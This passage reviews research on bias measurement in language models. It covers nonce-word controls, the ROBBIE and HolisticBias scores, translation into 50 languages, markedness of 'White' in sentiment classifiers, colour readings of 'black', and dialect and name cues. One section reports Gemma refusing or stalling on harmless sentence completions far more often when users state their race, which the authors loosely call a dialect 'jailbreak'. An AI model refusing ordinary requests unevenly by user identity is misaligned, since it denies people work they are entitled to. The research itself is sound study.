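The nonce terms don't refer to any group, so any difference a test finds among them is spurious. This makes them a useful control, though a small one. Smith and colleagues calculated a version of the likelihood measure for RoBERTa. In the template "[noun phrase] is a person", 25% of the nonce pairs differed significantly, the lowest share of any axis. In "[plural noun phrase] are people", 57% did, the third-highest share, slightly below ability (60%) and well above religion (37%) and age (32%).

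For replies, the comparison is more informative. These are the larger BlenderBot's Full Gen Bias scores within several axes:

| Axis | Full Gen Bias × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Characteristics | 10.84 |
| Ability | 9.59 |
| Race and ethnicity | 5.78 |
| Nonsense words | 5.46 |
| Religion | 5.40 |
| Nationality | 3.74 |

Words for religions changed the style of the replies about as much as nonsense words did. Part of the nonsense score may come from confusion about particular words, and part from chance. The 240,000 replies are roughly 15 per descriptor per template, and averages of so few replies differ somewhat even when the descriptor has no effect. Full Gen Bias doesn't subtract this random variation, so a model that ignored the descriptor would still score above zero. The ability score is well above the nonsense score, so the finding about disability is more convincing than any claim about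 religion.

An unfamiliar word can also raise a classifier's offensiveness score. Smith and colleagues ran their sentences through an unsafe-dialogue classifier. It gave "I love" sentences containing "fitch" or "tannin" an average offensiveness probability of about 75%, similar to those containing "with a limb difference". For "with a PhD", the figure was below 2.5%. The high score for "with a limb difference" could therefore reflect the phrase's rarity as well as its reference to disability.

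The bias score in *ROBBIE* also counted nonsense words as disadvantaged groups. The score is the percentage of descriptors counted as disadvantaged, and a descriptor counts unless the evidence shows that its rate of negative continuations is below the average for all prompts. With the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, six of the eight nonsense words and 84.5% of all descriptors counted. With GPT-2 XL, two nonsense words and 66.8% of descriptors did. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, changing the sampling settings raised the number of nonsense words counted from zero to four.

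The definition of the score accounts for part of this. Esiobu and colleagues count a descriptor if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is above the average rate. If a model treated every group identically, each group's true rate would equal the average, and the upper end would almost always exceed it. The model would score close to 100%, although Esiobu and colleagues describe zero as ideal.

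### Do common terms get better replies?

If wording matters as much as these controls suggest, axes with a wider range of common and rare terms might be expected to show more bias. Esiobu and colleagues counted the share of documents containing each descriptor in four collections of text: Common Crawl, OpenWebText2, English Wikipedia and Hacker News. They compared the spread of these frequencies with the Full Gen Bias scores on four axes:

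| Axis | Standard deviation of term frequencies (percentage points) | DialoGPT | BlenderBot 2.0 (larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sex | 0.55 | 2.61 | 7.47 |
| Religion | 0.73 | 2.20 | 5.40 |
| Race and ethnicity | 2.14 | 3.09 | 5.78 |
| Age | 2.54 | 2.31 | 4.28 |

Esiobu and colleagues found no strong relation. BlenderBot's scores tended to be lower where the frequencies varied more, but four axes are too few to establish a trend. They also warn that the text collections in which they counted words were not the ones used to train these two models. Their counts include other senses of the words. "Old" appears in 14.5% of documents, and many of those must be describing things such as houses or ideas, not people.

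This comparison can't rule out an effect of frequency on individual terms. Smith and colleagues looked for one using a sample of 10 million examples from BlenderBot's training data. Few descriptors that were common in the sample led to confused replies. The exceptions included "pan", "ace" and "poly", which are common words but rarely refer to sexuality. Confusion, at least, therefore seems to depend on how often a term appears in the training data in the relevant sense.

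The counts in *ROBBIE* also show signs of the male default. On average across the collections, "female" appears in 3.5% of documents and "male" in 2.7%. Yet in Common Crawl, by far the largest collection, 48% of documents contain a form of "he" and only 27% a form of "she". Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers use "female" more often because it marks a departure from the assumed gender. On these figures, a tester who writes "a male doctor" is using the rarer adjective, even though men are mentioned more often.

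### Translating the list

English makes it easy to swap one descriptor before a noun for another. Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, concluded that many other languages don't allow this, because changing the descriptor can require changes elsewhere in the sentence. So they had professional linguists translate whole sentences into 50 languages. To make the work manageable, they reduced the list to 118 descriptors and three templates, which produced 325 English sentences and 20,459 in total.

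Costa-jussà and colleagues dropped the descriptor "Cuban-American" because it is specific to the United States and "blicket" because it is specific to English. They changed "graying" to "going gray" and "non-native" to the narrower term "immigrant". They also removed combinations that made no sense, such as "an unmarried child". The resulting race axis includes Black, Asian, Hispanic and Indigenous people but has no term for White people, so a tester can't use it to compare Black and White people.

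A translated sentence can also mark a group differently. The linguists could leave out "person" or "people" where it sounded unnatural, so a descriptor that accompanies a noun in English may stand alone in another language. Translation can also require a grammatical gender that the English sentence doesn't specify. "I'm a homemaker" becomes *Soy amo de casa* in Spanish if the speaker is a man and *Soy ama de casa* if she is a woman. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that Meta's translation model NLLB translated the feminine version into Catalan correctly but turned the masculine version into a phrase meaning "the lord of the house".

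Costa-jussà and colleagues measured gender differences with spBLEU, which scores a machine translation by its overlap with a human one. For 26 languages, translations from English scored about 8 points higher, on average, against masculine references than against feminine ones. This shows that the model usually produced masculine forms, but those forms do not always refer only to men. The researchers note that in most Romance languages the masculine plural for "friends" also covers a mixed group. The ambiguity between a general and a specific reading therefore affects the reference translations as well as the prompts.

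### What a long list can find

*Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) takes most of its traits from HolisticBias but indicates ethnicity and gender with first names, so its sentences don't need an unusual majority term such as "White". Because some names are more common than others, the paper adjusts each sentence's perplexity, multiplying it by the ratio of its group's average to the overall average. As printed, this would widen the gap between common and rare names, whereas dividing by the ratio would narrow it. The formula may be a misprint, because the correction helped five of seven models match stereotypes to the right group, raising GPT-2's accuracy from 31.8% to 50.0%.

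Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, argue that it is hard to compile word lists for every kind of bias, and propose a training method meant to reduce several kinds at once without lists. Smith and colleagues had already considered measuring bias without lists. They thought that a tester without a list can't be sure which groups the test includes, and that nobody can hold the tester accountable for leaving some out. A list also lets a developer trace a bad reply to a particular term.

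The best argument for HolisticBias is its breadth. The earlier test that Esiobu and colleagues expanded had 60 prompts covering only gender, race and sexual orientation, so it could not have shown how a chatbot responds to someone with hearing loss. Smith and colleagues didn't have to predict that response, because they measured 217 styles and looked for the ones that varied most. They found that BlenderBot expressed pity and confusion, as well as envy towards people described as "swole" or "bearded".

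The finding about pity also avoids much of the difficulty with majority terms, because telling a woman "I'm sorry you're hard of hearing" is condescending whatever the chatbot would say to a "non-disabled" woman. The pity is also not simply a response to the mention of a personal attribute. In one of the published examples, a user introduced herself as a left-handed grandma, and the chatbot replied that it was one too.

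Estimating the size of a gap requires more care, but a long list provides some of what a tester needs. The tester can average the results for each group's terms before comparing groups, so that twenty synonyms don't count twenty times. The difference between a model's responses to "bi" and "bisexual" can serve as a paraphrase baseline for the difference between its responses to "bisexual" and "straight". Adding the 780 sentences without a descriptor would lengthen the list by less than 0.2%, and would let the tester compare a model's response to "a non-disabled parent" with its response to "a parent".

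## Classification tests in which naming White people lowers the score

Each sentence in a classification test has a known sentiment label (positive, neutral or negative), which shows whether a model's answer is right. Smith and colleagues had no such standard for a chatbot's replies, though they could measure how much the replies varied from one descriptor to another.

Kohankhaki and colleagues ran such a test for race, and the result surprised them. The models tended to misclassify positive and neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences named White people, and to misclassify fewer sentences about White people as positive. They attribute this to the wording rather than to bias against White people, much as the earlier worked example did with its penalty for the phrase "White doctor". This explanation is less certain than the pattern itself, which is consistent across models.

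### Sentences and models

Kohankhaki and colleagues filled three sets of templates with words for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White.

| Set | Example | Sentences about White people (negative / neutral / positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage." | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| NS-Prompts | "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." | 0 / 4,440 / 0 |
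| Regard | "___ was a pimp." | 220 / 110 / 175 |

The Amazon and Regard templates come from earlier bias tests. The original Regard sentences had two separately labeled halves. One sentence, for example, said that somebody was a pimp and that her friend was happy. Kohankhaki and colleagues kept only the half about the named person, so the label reflects how the sentence portrays that person.

They turned language models into sentiment classifiers in two ways. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned the models on 11,855 sentences labeled for sentiment. Their description lists ten models: two sizes of RoBERTa, four of OPT, two of Llama-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their results include an eleventh, OPT-13B. They kept five trained versions of each model and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the differences among the five.

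In the other experiment, they asked six models whether a text was negative, neutral or positive. The models were OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some prompts contained only the question, some added nine labelled examples, and some added an instruction to think step by step. For race, this experiment used only the Amazon sentences.

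### The gap measure

The measure is built on false-positive rates. For the label "negative", this is the share of positive and neutral sentences that the model wrongly calls negative. For the label "positive", it is the share of negative and neutral sentences that the model wrongly calls positive. The gap for a group *g* is its rate minus the average of all the groups' rates:

*d*(*g*) = *r*(*g*) − *r̄*.

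Each group counts equally in the average *r̄*, however many sentences it has. The example below uses the sentence counts from the Amazon set, but the errors are invented.

| Group | Positive and neutral sentences | Called negative | Rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| African American | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | +0.03 |
| American Indian | 600 | 60 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Hispanic | 400 | 40 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
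| Pacific Islander | 400 | 36 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| Asian | 200 | 16 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The average rate is 0.12, so the gap for White people is +0.08. The span, the distance between the highest and lowest gaps, is also 0.12.

If a model treats a group unfavourably, the gap should be positive for sentences wrongly labelled negative and negative for sentences wrongly labelled positive. Kohankhaki and colleagues leave out sentences wrongly labelled neutral. Some of these were actually positive and others negative, so a high rate could mean either favourable or unfavourable treatment.

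The gaps always add up to zero, so a group's gap depends on which other groups are in the test. If the tester in the example had included only White people and African Americans, the average would be 0.175, and the African American gap would change from +0.03 to −0.025 even though the model's answers were the same. Only the difference between two groups, here 0.05, stays the same when the list of groups changes.

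### Results

On the Amazon sentences, most of the fine-tuned models had a wrongly negative gap for White people significantly above zero, and all had a wrongly positive gap significantly below zero. The larger OPT models, Llama-2 and Mistral also classified sentences about African Americans and Asians as negative too often, though the excess was smaller.

The job descriptions in NS-Prompts gave a weaker result. RoBERTa and Llama-2 classified descriptions of White workers as negative more often than average, while the other models had gaps near zero. But every model classified significantly fewer of these descriptions as positive. Many of the models showed the same tendencies on the Regard sentences, with somewhat smaller gaps.

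The prompted models had wider confidence intervals because their answers varied more and were less accurate. Even so, the White and African American gaps were unfavourable in most settings.

Kohankhaki and colleagues also checked how often the White group was at either end of the span. It was there in 58% of cases for wrongly negative labels and 100% for wrongly positive ones. Eleven models and three sets of sentences make 33 cases, so 58% is 19 of them. If the six groups were interchangeable, the White group would be at either end in about 11 cases.

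Each span below is the distance between the two groups that were furthest apart, averaged over the three sets of sentences. White people were not always one of those two groups.

| Fine-tuned model | Accuracy on Amazon sentences | Span, wrongly negative | Span, wrongly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 64.7% | 0.207 | 0.143 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 62.4% | 0.198 | 0.154 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.3% | 0.144 | 0.133 |
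| RoBERTa-125M | 63.5% | 0.126 | 0.152 |
| OPT-350M | 69.2% | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| OPT-1.3B | 73.9% | 0.104 | 0.128 |
| OPT-6.7B | 73.7% | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| OPT-13B | not given | 0.056 | 0.144 |
| OPT-125M | 68.7% | 0.039 | 0.136 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 0.032 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.2% | 0.020 | 0.089 |

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the newest models in the table, have the smallest spans for wrongly negative labels. Kohankhaki and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models may be less affected by markedness. The results for wrongly positive labels give less support for that. Mistral's span for these labels is among the larger ones, and both models had some of the largest White gaps for them on the Amazon sentences.

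Accuracy may also explain part of the improvement, since a model that makes few mistakes can't have large differences in error rates between groups. Of the ten models with a reported accuracy, the four least accurate have the four widest spans for wrongly negative labels, and the two most accurate have the narrowest. Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that accuracy explains the White result, because the pattern appears in both accurate and inaccurate models. That is good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine the direction of the gap, but it could still affect the size.

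All of these models are small and dated by 2026 standards, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. The results may not hold for current assistants.

### Rare words or words about racism

Kohankhaki and colleagues attribute the lower score when White people are named to markedness. A template that says "White" is unlike most of the text the model learned from, and the mismatch may cause mistakes. They add that human readers are good at recognizing what a text leaves unsaid, while a model trained only to predict the next word may not be.

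Their best evidence comes from repeating the prompting experiment with Amazon templates for sexuality and gender. Sentences naming heterosexual people or men had the same unfavourable pattern as sentences naming White people, though fewer of the gaps for men were statistically significant. Being White, heterosexual and male are different things, but each is the usual default. Rauh and colleagues similarly doubt that it means much to compare how likely a model is to write "gay marriage" and "straight marriage", because writers rarely specify that a marriage is straight.

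For race, however, rarity alone wrongly predicts that American Indians and Pacific Islanders would have the largest gaps. In the news text that Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez counted, "White" appeared before "man" about fifty times as often as "Native American" did, and "a Pacific Islander cartoonist" is surely an odder phrase than "a White cartoonist". Unfamiliar wording also doesn't explain why the mistakes lean towards "negative", since it could just as well cause more mistakes in both directions.

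American writers often mention that somebody is Black, so the mismatch shouldn't affect sentences that name African Americans. Yet on the Regard sentences, the White and African American gaps were highly correlated in RoBERTa, the small OPT models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Prejudice could be lowering one group's scores and odd wording the other's, but the gap measure can't distinguish these causes, and a single cause would be a simpler explanation.

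One possible explanation is that writers use both "Black" and "White" when they discuss racism, so a model may have learned to expect an unpleasant topic after either word. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) reports such associations in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It lists one word linked with each race for each of eight model sizes, and the words for "White" include "Supremacist", "Supremacy", "Aryan" and "Privileged". The largest version gave "Supremacist", but after further training on texts chosen to reflect particular values, it gave "Canadians".

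This is still a marking effect, because writers who seldom mention whiteness will mention it mostly when race is the topic. But the effect comes from the topics "White" appears with rather than the word's rarity. If rarity were the cause, adding more sentences with "White" to the training text should help, whatever they are about. But if subject matter is the cause, more articles about white supremacy would make the problem worse, and the model would need sentences that mention White dentists and White bus drivers in everyday contexts.

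Counts from training text support part of this account. *The Pile* (2021) describes a large public collection of text for training language models and measures the sentiment of words that appear near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". It uses whole phrases because "black" and "white" alone often don't refer to race. The average was negative for every racial group, possibly because news articles often describe suspects by race. That suggests a general penalty for naming race, but "white" had the third-highest sentiment, behind "hispanic/latino" and "asian", and "black" had the lowest. If models only reproduced these averages, White people would do better than Black people.

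### Templates with their own connotations

In some of the Amazon sentences, the word "White" conveys more than a person's race. "A splendid show of Hispanic heritage" suggests music and food, but the same sentence with "White" could easily describe a white nationalist rally, and many people would hesitate to call it positive. Another template is about being sick of a group's stereotypes, and people usually have different complaints in mind when they talk about White stereotypes and Asian ones. Each template has the same label for all six groups, so any such difference counts as the model's mistake.

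The job descriptions don't have this problem, and most models were no more likely to wrongly label them negative when they described White people. Phrases like "White heritage" may therefore account for many of the negative errors in the Amazon set. They can't account for all of the results, because every model also labeled fewer descriptions of White workers positive.

Kohankhaki and colleagues take the agreement between fine-tuning and prompting as strong evidence that the pattern comes from the models themselves. The agreement does make fine-tuning an unlikely cause, but both experiments on the Amazon set used the same sentences, so the sentences could still be the cause.

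The number of words per group matters too. The White and Asian groups each have 300 Amazon sentences, African Americans, Hispanics and Pacific Islanders have 600 each, and American Indians have 900. The other two sets have the same proportions, which suggests that each template used one word for White people, one for Asian people, and two or three for each of the other groups. If so, any effect specific to the word "White" counts fully toward the White gap, while an effect specific to one African American term is averaged with that of another term. Groups with only one word are more likely to end up at the extremes, even if these effects are equally large for every word.

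The confidence intervals measure how much the gap varies when the researchers train or run the model again on the same words, so they don't include any change from writing "Caucasian" instead.

### The missing baseline

Labeling a job description positive is a mistake, and the models made this mistake less often with White workers than with the average group. The positive labels for sentences about a Hispanic or an Asian cartoonist may be the result that needs explaining.

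Suppose a model calls 5% of the descriptions of White workers positive and 15% of the descriptions of each of the other five groups. The average across the six groups is 13.3%, so the gap for White workers is −8.3 percentage points. If the model calls 5% of the descriptions positive when they name no race, then adding "White" has no effect and naming any of the other groups raises the score. If it calls 15% positive when they name no race, then adding "White" lowers the score and naming the other groups has no effect. Kohankhaki and colleagues recommend a comparison with unspecified prompts but didn't run one, so their gaps are consistent with both cases.

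In 2021, DeepMind tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The ___ person could", with either a race word or nothing in the blank. A separate program rated the sentiment of each continuation. Continuations of prompts with "White" and "Black" both scored notably low, while those of prompts with no race word averaged slightly above neutral. Gopher often wrote about race, racism and skin after either race word, and about life, time and cars when there was none. Rauh and colleagues, drawing on their experience of analysing Gopher, cite its sentiment results as a case where markedness affects the analysis.

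The Gopher result supports the view that naming White people lowers the score, at least in free text, and the subject-matter explanation fits it better than simple rarity does. But the result doesn't separate the effect of the word from that of the group, because nobody knows which people the unspecified "person" represented in Gopher.

A more recent experiment with an unspecified condition gave a different picture. Guidetti and Ryan (2026), in *From Minds to Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 14 questions about subjects such as successful entrepreneurs, brave leaders and wedding traditions. Each question had eight versions that named a group and one that didn't. A program rated the answers from −1 to +1:

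| Group named | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| European | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.54 |
| Indigenous American | 0.51 |
| Native American | 0.48 |
| African American | 0.45 |
| Latino | 0.39 |
| None | 0.35 |
| Indigenous Australian | 0.28 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.27 |

Here the usual majority group came first, and most of the group terms raised the score. But the evidence is weak, because each model answered each question only once and no two conditions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The overall effect of race was just significant in the main analysis (p = 0.042) but not when Guidetti and Ryan repeated the analysis on ranks (p = 0.145). The unspecified questions also differed from the others in asking where the person or practice came from.

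The experiment doesn't contradict Kohankhaki and colleagues, because it used a different task and a different word. "European" is a natural way to describe a composer or a wedding custom, and it doesn't suggest an article about racism. The low scores in the earlier tests may come from the word "White" more than from any mention of the majority group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models, so this comparison gives little evidence about current ones.

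### Earlier hints

*The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, cited older results with GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models as signs of the same problem. The published version omits this passage, and the claim about GPT-3 doesn't match the original results.

The preprint stated that GPT-3's sentiment was generally lower for White people than for other groups, including Black people. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that "Black" had the lowest sentiment in five of the seven models tested, so "White" can have been lowest in at most two. "Asian" was highest in three. The researchers generated 800 continuations for each of several prompts, such as "The ___ man was very", and scored the sentiment of the words that appeared unusually often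 with each race.

The preprint also credited the GPT-3 researchers with the idea that results for an unspecified race represent White people better than results for "White" do. But the race prompts in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* all name a race. DeepMind's test of Gopher used unspecified prompts, so the preprint may have mixed up the two. The GPT-3 researchers did warn that their prompts had led the models to talk about race, so the results don't show how the models write about people when nobody has raised the subject.

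According to Kohankhaki and colleagues, Gopher tended to classify real online comments about Black, White and Muslim people as toxic more often than comments about other groups. If the result for White people is right, an artificial template can't have caused it. However, comments that mention White people may well be arguments about race.

Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained language models to be helpful and harmless. They report in a preprint that this training generally raised the sentiment of generated text for all groups, but that text about Black and White people had the lowest sentiment both before and after. Together with the Gopher result, this suggests that the similarity between "Black" and "White" is more than a peculiarity of three sets of templates. It doesn't show whether unusual wording is the reason.

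### What would count as proof

Kohankhaki and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is a conjecture. They say that confirming it would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that marks every group consistently, then running the same templates again. If the White gap disappeared, the way writers mention race would be a likely cause. They left this for future work because the text would be hard to collect and the training would be expensive.

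The experiment might still not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of subject matter. Marking race consistently would mean adding "White" to many ordinary sentences about doctors and neighbours, which would make the word both more common and less closely associated with racism. Either change could shrink the gap.

Kohankhaki and colleagues would prefer not to insert group terms. They point to studies that identify people's groups from records, self-description or a classifier, and report that those studies don't show the same odd pattern. But one of those studies tested software that reads chest X-rays, which contain no race words and have no sentiment, so its results are hard to compare with the results discussed here.

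Testers could run an easier test by replacing "White" with "European American". "A European American cartoonist" is a rarer phrase than "a White cartoonist", but writers use it less in arguments about racism. It should score lower than "a White cartoonist" if unfamiliar wording lowers the score, and higher if the word's usual subject matter does.

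## Different words and cues for the same group

Replacing "White" with "European American" keeps the group the same, so any change in the score must come from the wording. Testers can also vary the type of cue, because a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation can suggest that someone is Black.

### Near-synonyms

Words for the same group are rarely exact synonyms. "Female" and "girl" both indicate gender, but "girl" also suggests youth and informality. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the DeepMind paper that introduced Gopher, measured gender bias by comparing the probabilities of male and female words after an occupation. Rauh and colleagues report that the result varied between terms such as "female" and "girl". The measured bias was substantially lower with only "male" and "female" than with the full list of gendered words. Age may be part of the reason, because a model that had learned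 that few plumbers are girls would look more biased against women.

Changing the verb in the template from "was" to "is" also altered the trends. The verb carries no information about gender, so the effect of changing it could serve as a paraphrase baseline for the effect of changing "female" to "girl".

Some tests treat such terms as interchangeable. *RedditBias* (2021), a bias test for conversational models, lists "Black people", "African-Americans", "Africans", "Negroes" and "dark-skinned people" as terms for one group. It also pairs terms across races, matching "black" with "white", "african american" with "anglo american", and "negroes" with "caucasians". "Negroes" is dated and offends many readers, while "Caucasian" still appears on official forms, so a gap between those two could come from their connotations. Few Americans call themselves "Anglo American", and most Africans are not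 American. When a score combines these pairs, readers can't tell from it which pair produced the gap.

Direct comparisons of "Black" with "African American" in language models are hard to find. The closest evidence so far is the urn experiment in Spanish, where Luna's explanations differed between *afrodescendiente* and *negro*.

Evidence on disability terms is thinner still, and the comparison is harder. "An autistic person" is identity-first wording and "a person with autism" is person-first. The second phrase is longer and has a different word order, so a model might respond to the grammar. A tester could estimate that effect by comparing "a red-haired person" with "a person with red hair". This would not control for differences in connotation, because writers often choose between the two disability terms on principle, and the two forms probably appear in different kinds of text.

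### When "black" is a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied how the colour meanings of "black" and "white" affect tests of Meta's Llama 3. They compared the base model, which only predicts text, with an aligned version that Meta trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

In the explicit test, the model stated how far it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In the implicit test, it matched the words itself. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant traits, or guilt and innocence. An unbiased model should score near 0% on the explicit test and, because it would match words at random, near 50% on the implicit one. The versions with 70 billion parameters scored as follows:

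| Test | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: matches "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

A tester who ran only the explicit test would conclude that alignment had removed most of the bias, although the association in the implicit test had become stronger.

When Sun and colleagues told the aligned model that the words were colours, its implicit score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the hint. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%. They infer that the aligned model treats an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so its training against racial stereotypes has no effect. Some of the zeros in the score for names may be refusals, since any answer that doesn't match the stereotype counts as zero.

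They looked for this reading inside the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model with activation patching, a method that copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. As a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for that word, called activations. Sun and colleagues

1. asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and recorded the probability of each answer;
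2. ran a word-matching prompt and saved the activations for "black" and "white";
3. asked the first question again, with the saved activations in place of the placeholder's own;
4. calculated how much the two probabilities had changed, averaged over the layers.

Their race-blind score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race":

*r* = Δ*P*(color) − Δ*P*(race).

A positive score means that the activations push the answer towards colour.

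| Words in the prompt | Aligned, implicit | Aligned, explicit | Base, implicit | Base, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |
| "black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |

In the aligned model, "black" and "white" in an ambiguous prompt score almost the same as words it has been told are colours, and very differently from names. The base model's scores are all close to zero, which Sun and colleagues interpret as awareness of both meanings. But those scores barely differ between names and colours, so the question may work poorly on a model without instruction training. Their second method, having the models describe their own activations in words, supports their account better. The aligned model mentioned race 74.4% less often than the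 base model did.

The best evidence that a model's reading of the ambiguous words affects its implicit bias comes from experiments that changed that reading. When Sun and colleagues patched activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" into the aligned 8-billion-parameter model, its implicit score fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model to treat the ambiguous words as racial lowered the score to 42.4%. However, this model scored 61.1% on the explicit test, where the larger model appeared unbiased, so applying the patching results to the larger model is an extrapolation.

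If their explanation is right, though, the implicit score is a poor measure of how the model treats Black people. A model that processes "black" as a colour may match it with "revolver" because many guns are black, and with "guilty" because English uses black for gloom and wrongdoing. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever somebody could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard makes sense for measuring the effect on readers, but if the score is used to measure a group effect, part of the 91.4% could be a spurious gap.

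The problem should be smaller in ordinary group-swap prompts, because "a Black doctor" leaves little doubt about the meaning. It is more serious in word lists and short fragments. A tester can check for the problem by repeating the test with names.

### Explicit mention and refusals

A clear statement of race may also make a model cautious, as Arnold and colleagues suggested when Luna declined to assess Black participants.

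*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared prompts in which users stated their identity with prompts in which their dialect suggested it. Haq and Saldías asked two models for one-sentence responses to 2,219 sentence openings based on Wikipedia articles about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". In the explicit prompts, the user introduced himself as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. In the dialect prompts, the instruction was in African American English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control prompt gave the instruction in standard English with no biography.

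Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B's results, for 2,201 prompts in each condition, were:

| Condition | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Total refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| States that he is White | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| States that he is Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| African American English | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
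| Singlish | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

A hard refusal declines the request outright. A soft refusal asks for the full prompt or for more context instead of answering.

Adding the White user's biography raised the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, twice the 8-point difference between the Black and White biographies. A tester who compared the Black user with the control would find a 24-point gap and might attribute all of it to race, although 16 of those points also appear for the White user.

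Haq and Saldías attribute the increase to safety training that makes models react to explicit identity terms. Their prompts can't isolate the effect of those terms, because the biography also adds a sex and a job. The job affected at least one answer, in which Gemma wished the Black user good luck with his sales work. The request for help is a less likely cause, since both dialect prompts contain one too. A biography that gave the sex and the job but no race would show how much of the 16 points comes from the word "White".

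The refusals also don't look much like safety behaviour. About 98% of them were soft, and it is reasonable to ask for the rest of an unfinished sentence. Haq and Saldías reply that the fragments were identical in every condition, so a real need for context wouldn't vary with the user's identity. That rules out the fragments as the only cause, but the biography may make a fragment look more like an unfinished message from a customer. Neither explanation accounts for the 8-point difference between the Black and White users, whose prompts differ by one word.

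Gemma refused slightly more often when the instruction was in African American English than when it was in standard English, and only Singlish lowered the refusal rate below the control's. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that gets around the model's safeguards, but this is true only in comparison with the biographies.

### Judgments from dialect and names

Dialect can change the direction of a result as well as its size. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared language models' stereotypes about African Americans mentioned explicitly in a prompt with their stereotypes about speakers of African American English. The stereotypes about speakers of the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments, including those from the 1930s. Explicit mentions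 of race produced much more favourable descriptions, and Haq and Saldías note that the difference was largest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4.

The pattern persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard English, and their writers as less educated and less hireable. Sixteen also rated the writers as less intelligent, although the difference was statistically significant in only 11. When names conveyed race instead, the disadvantage was far less widespread.

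A change of dialect also changes the text that the model is judging. "Professional tone" describes wording, and it had the largest gap, more than four times the gap for intelligence. A tester could add texts in informal standard English to measure how much of that gap is a response to informality. A lower intelligence rating is harder to justify by informality, because informal grammar is weak evidence of a writer's intelligence.

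Researchers disagree about whether an explicit label or a name brings out more bias. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that a descriptor such as "a Hispanic woman" may trigger more stereotypes than a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", because the training text links the descriptor more closely to claims about the group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) expected labels to produce guarded answers and names to reveal a disparity. Both could be right, since playing a character invites stereotypes more than recommending treatment does.

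Young and Matthews had four open-weight models assess six patients in acute pain, with race and sex either stated or suggested only by a name. No difference remained significant with either cue after correction for multiple comparisons. The result is evidence against a large hidden disparity in pain ratings, but differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions remain possible.

### Four cues for the same user

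The broadest comparison comes from Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They gave 14.8 million prompts to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. Each prompt asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or somebody else had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. Tonneau and colleagues signalled Black and White users in four ways:

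- a memory note with the user's first name, such as Tyrone;
- a memory note that stated the user's race, gender or both;
- an earlier conversation with a member of the group, for example about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power;
- for Black users only, a translation of the question into African American English.

For each question, they calculated how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue. They then correlated these changes between cues across questions. A correlation of 1 means two cues raised and lowered answers in the same pattern.

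| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names, same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, Black users | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |

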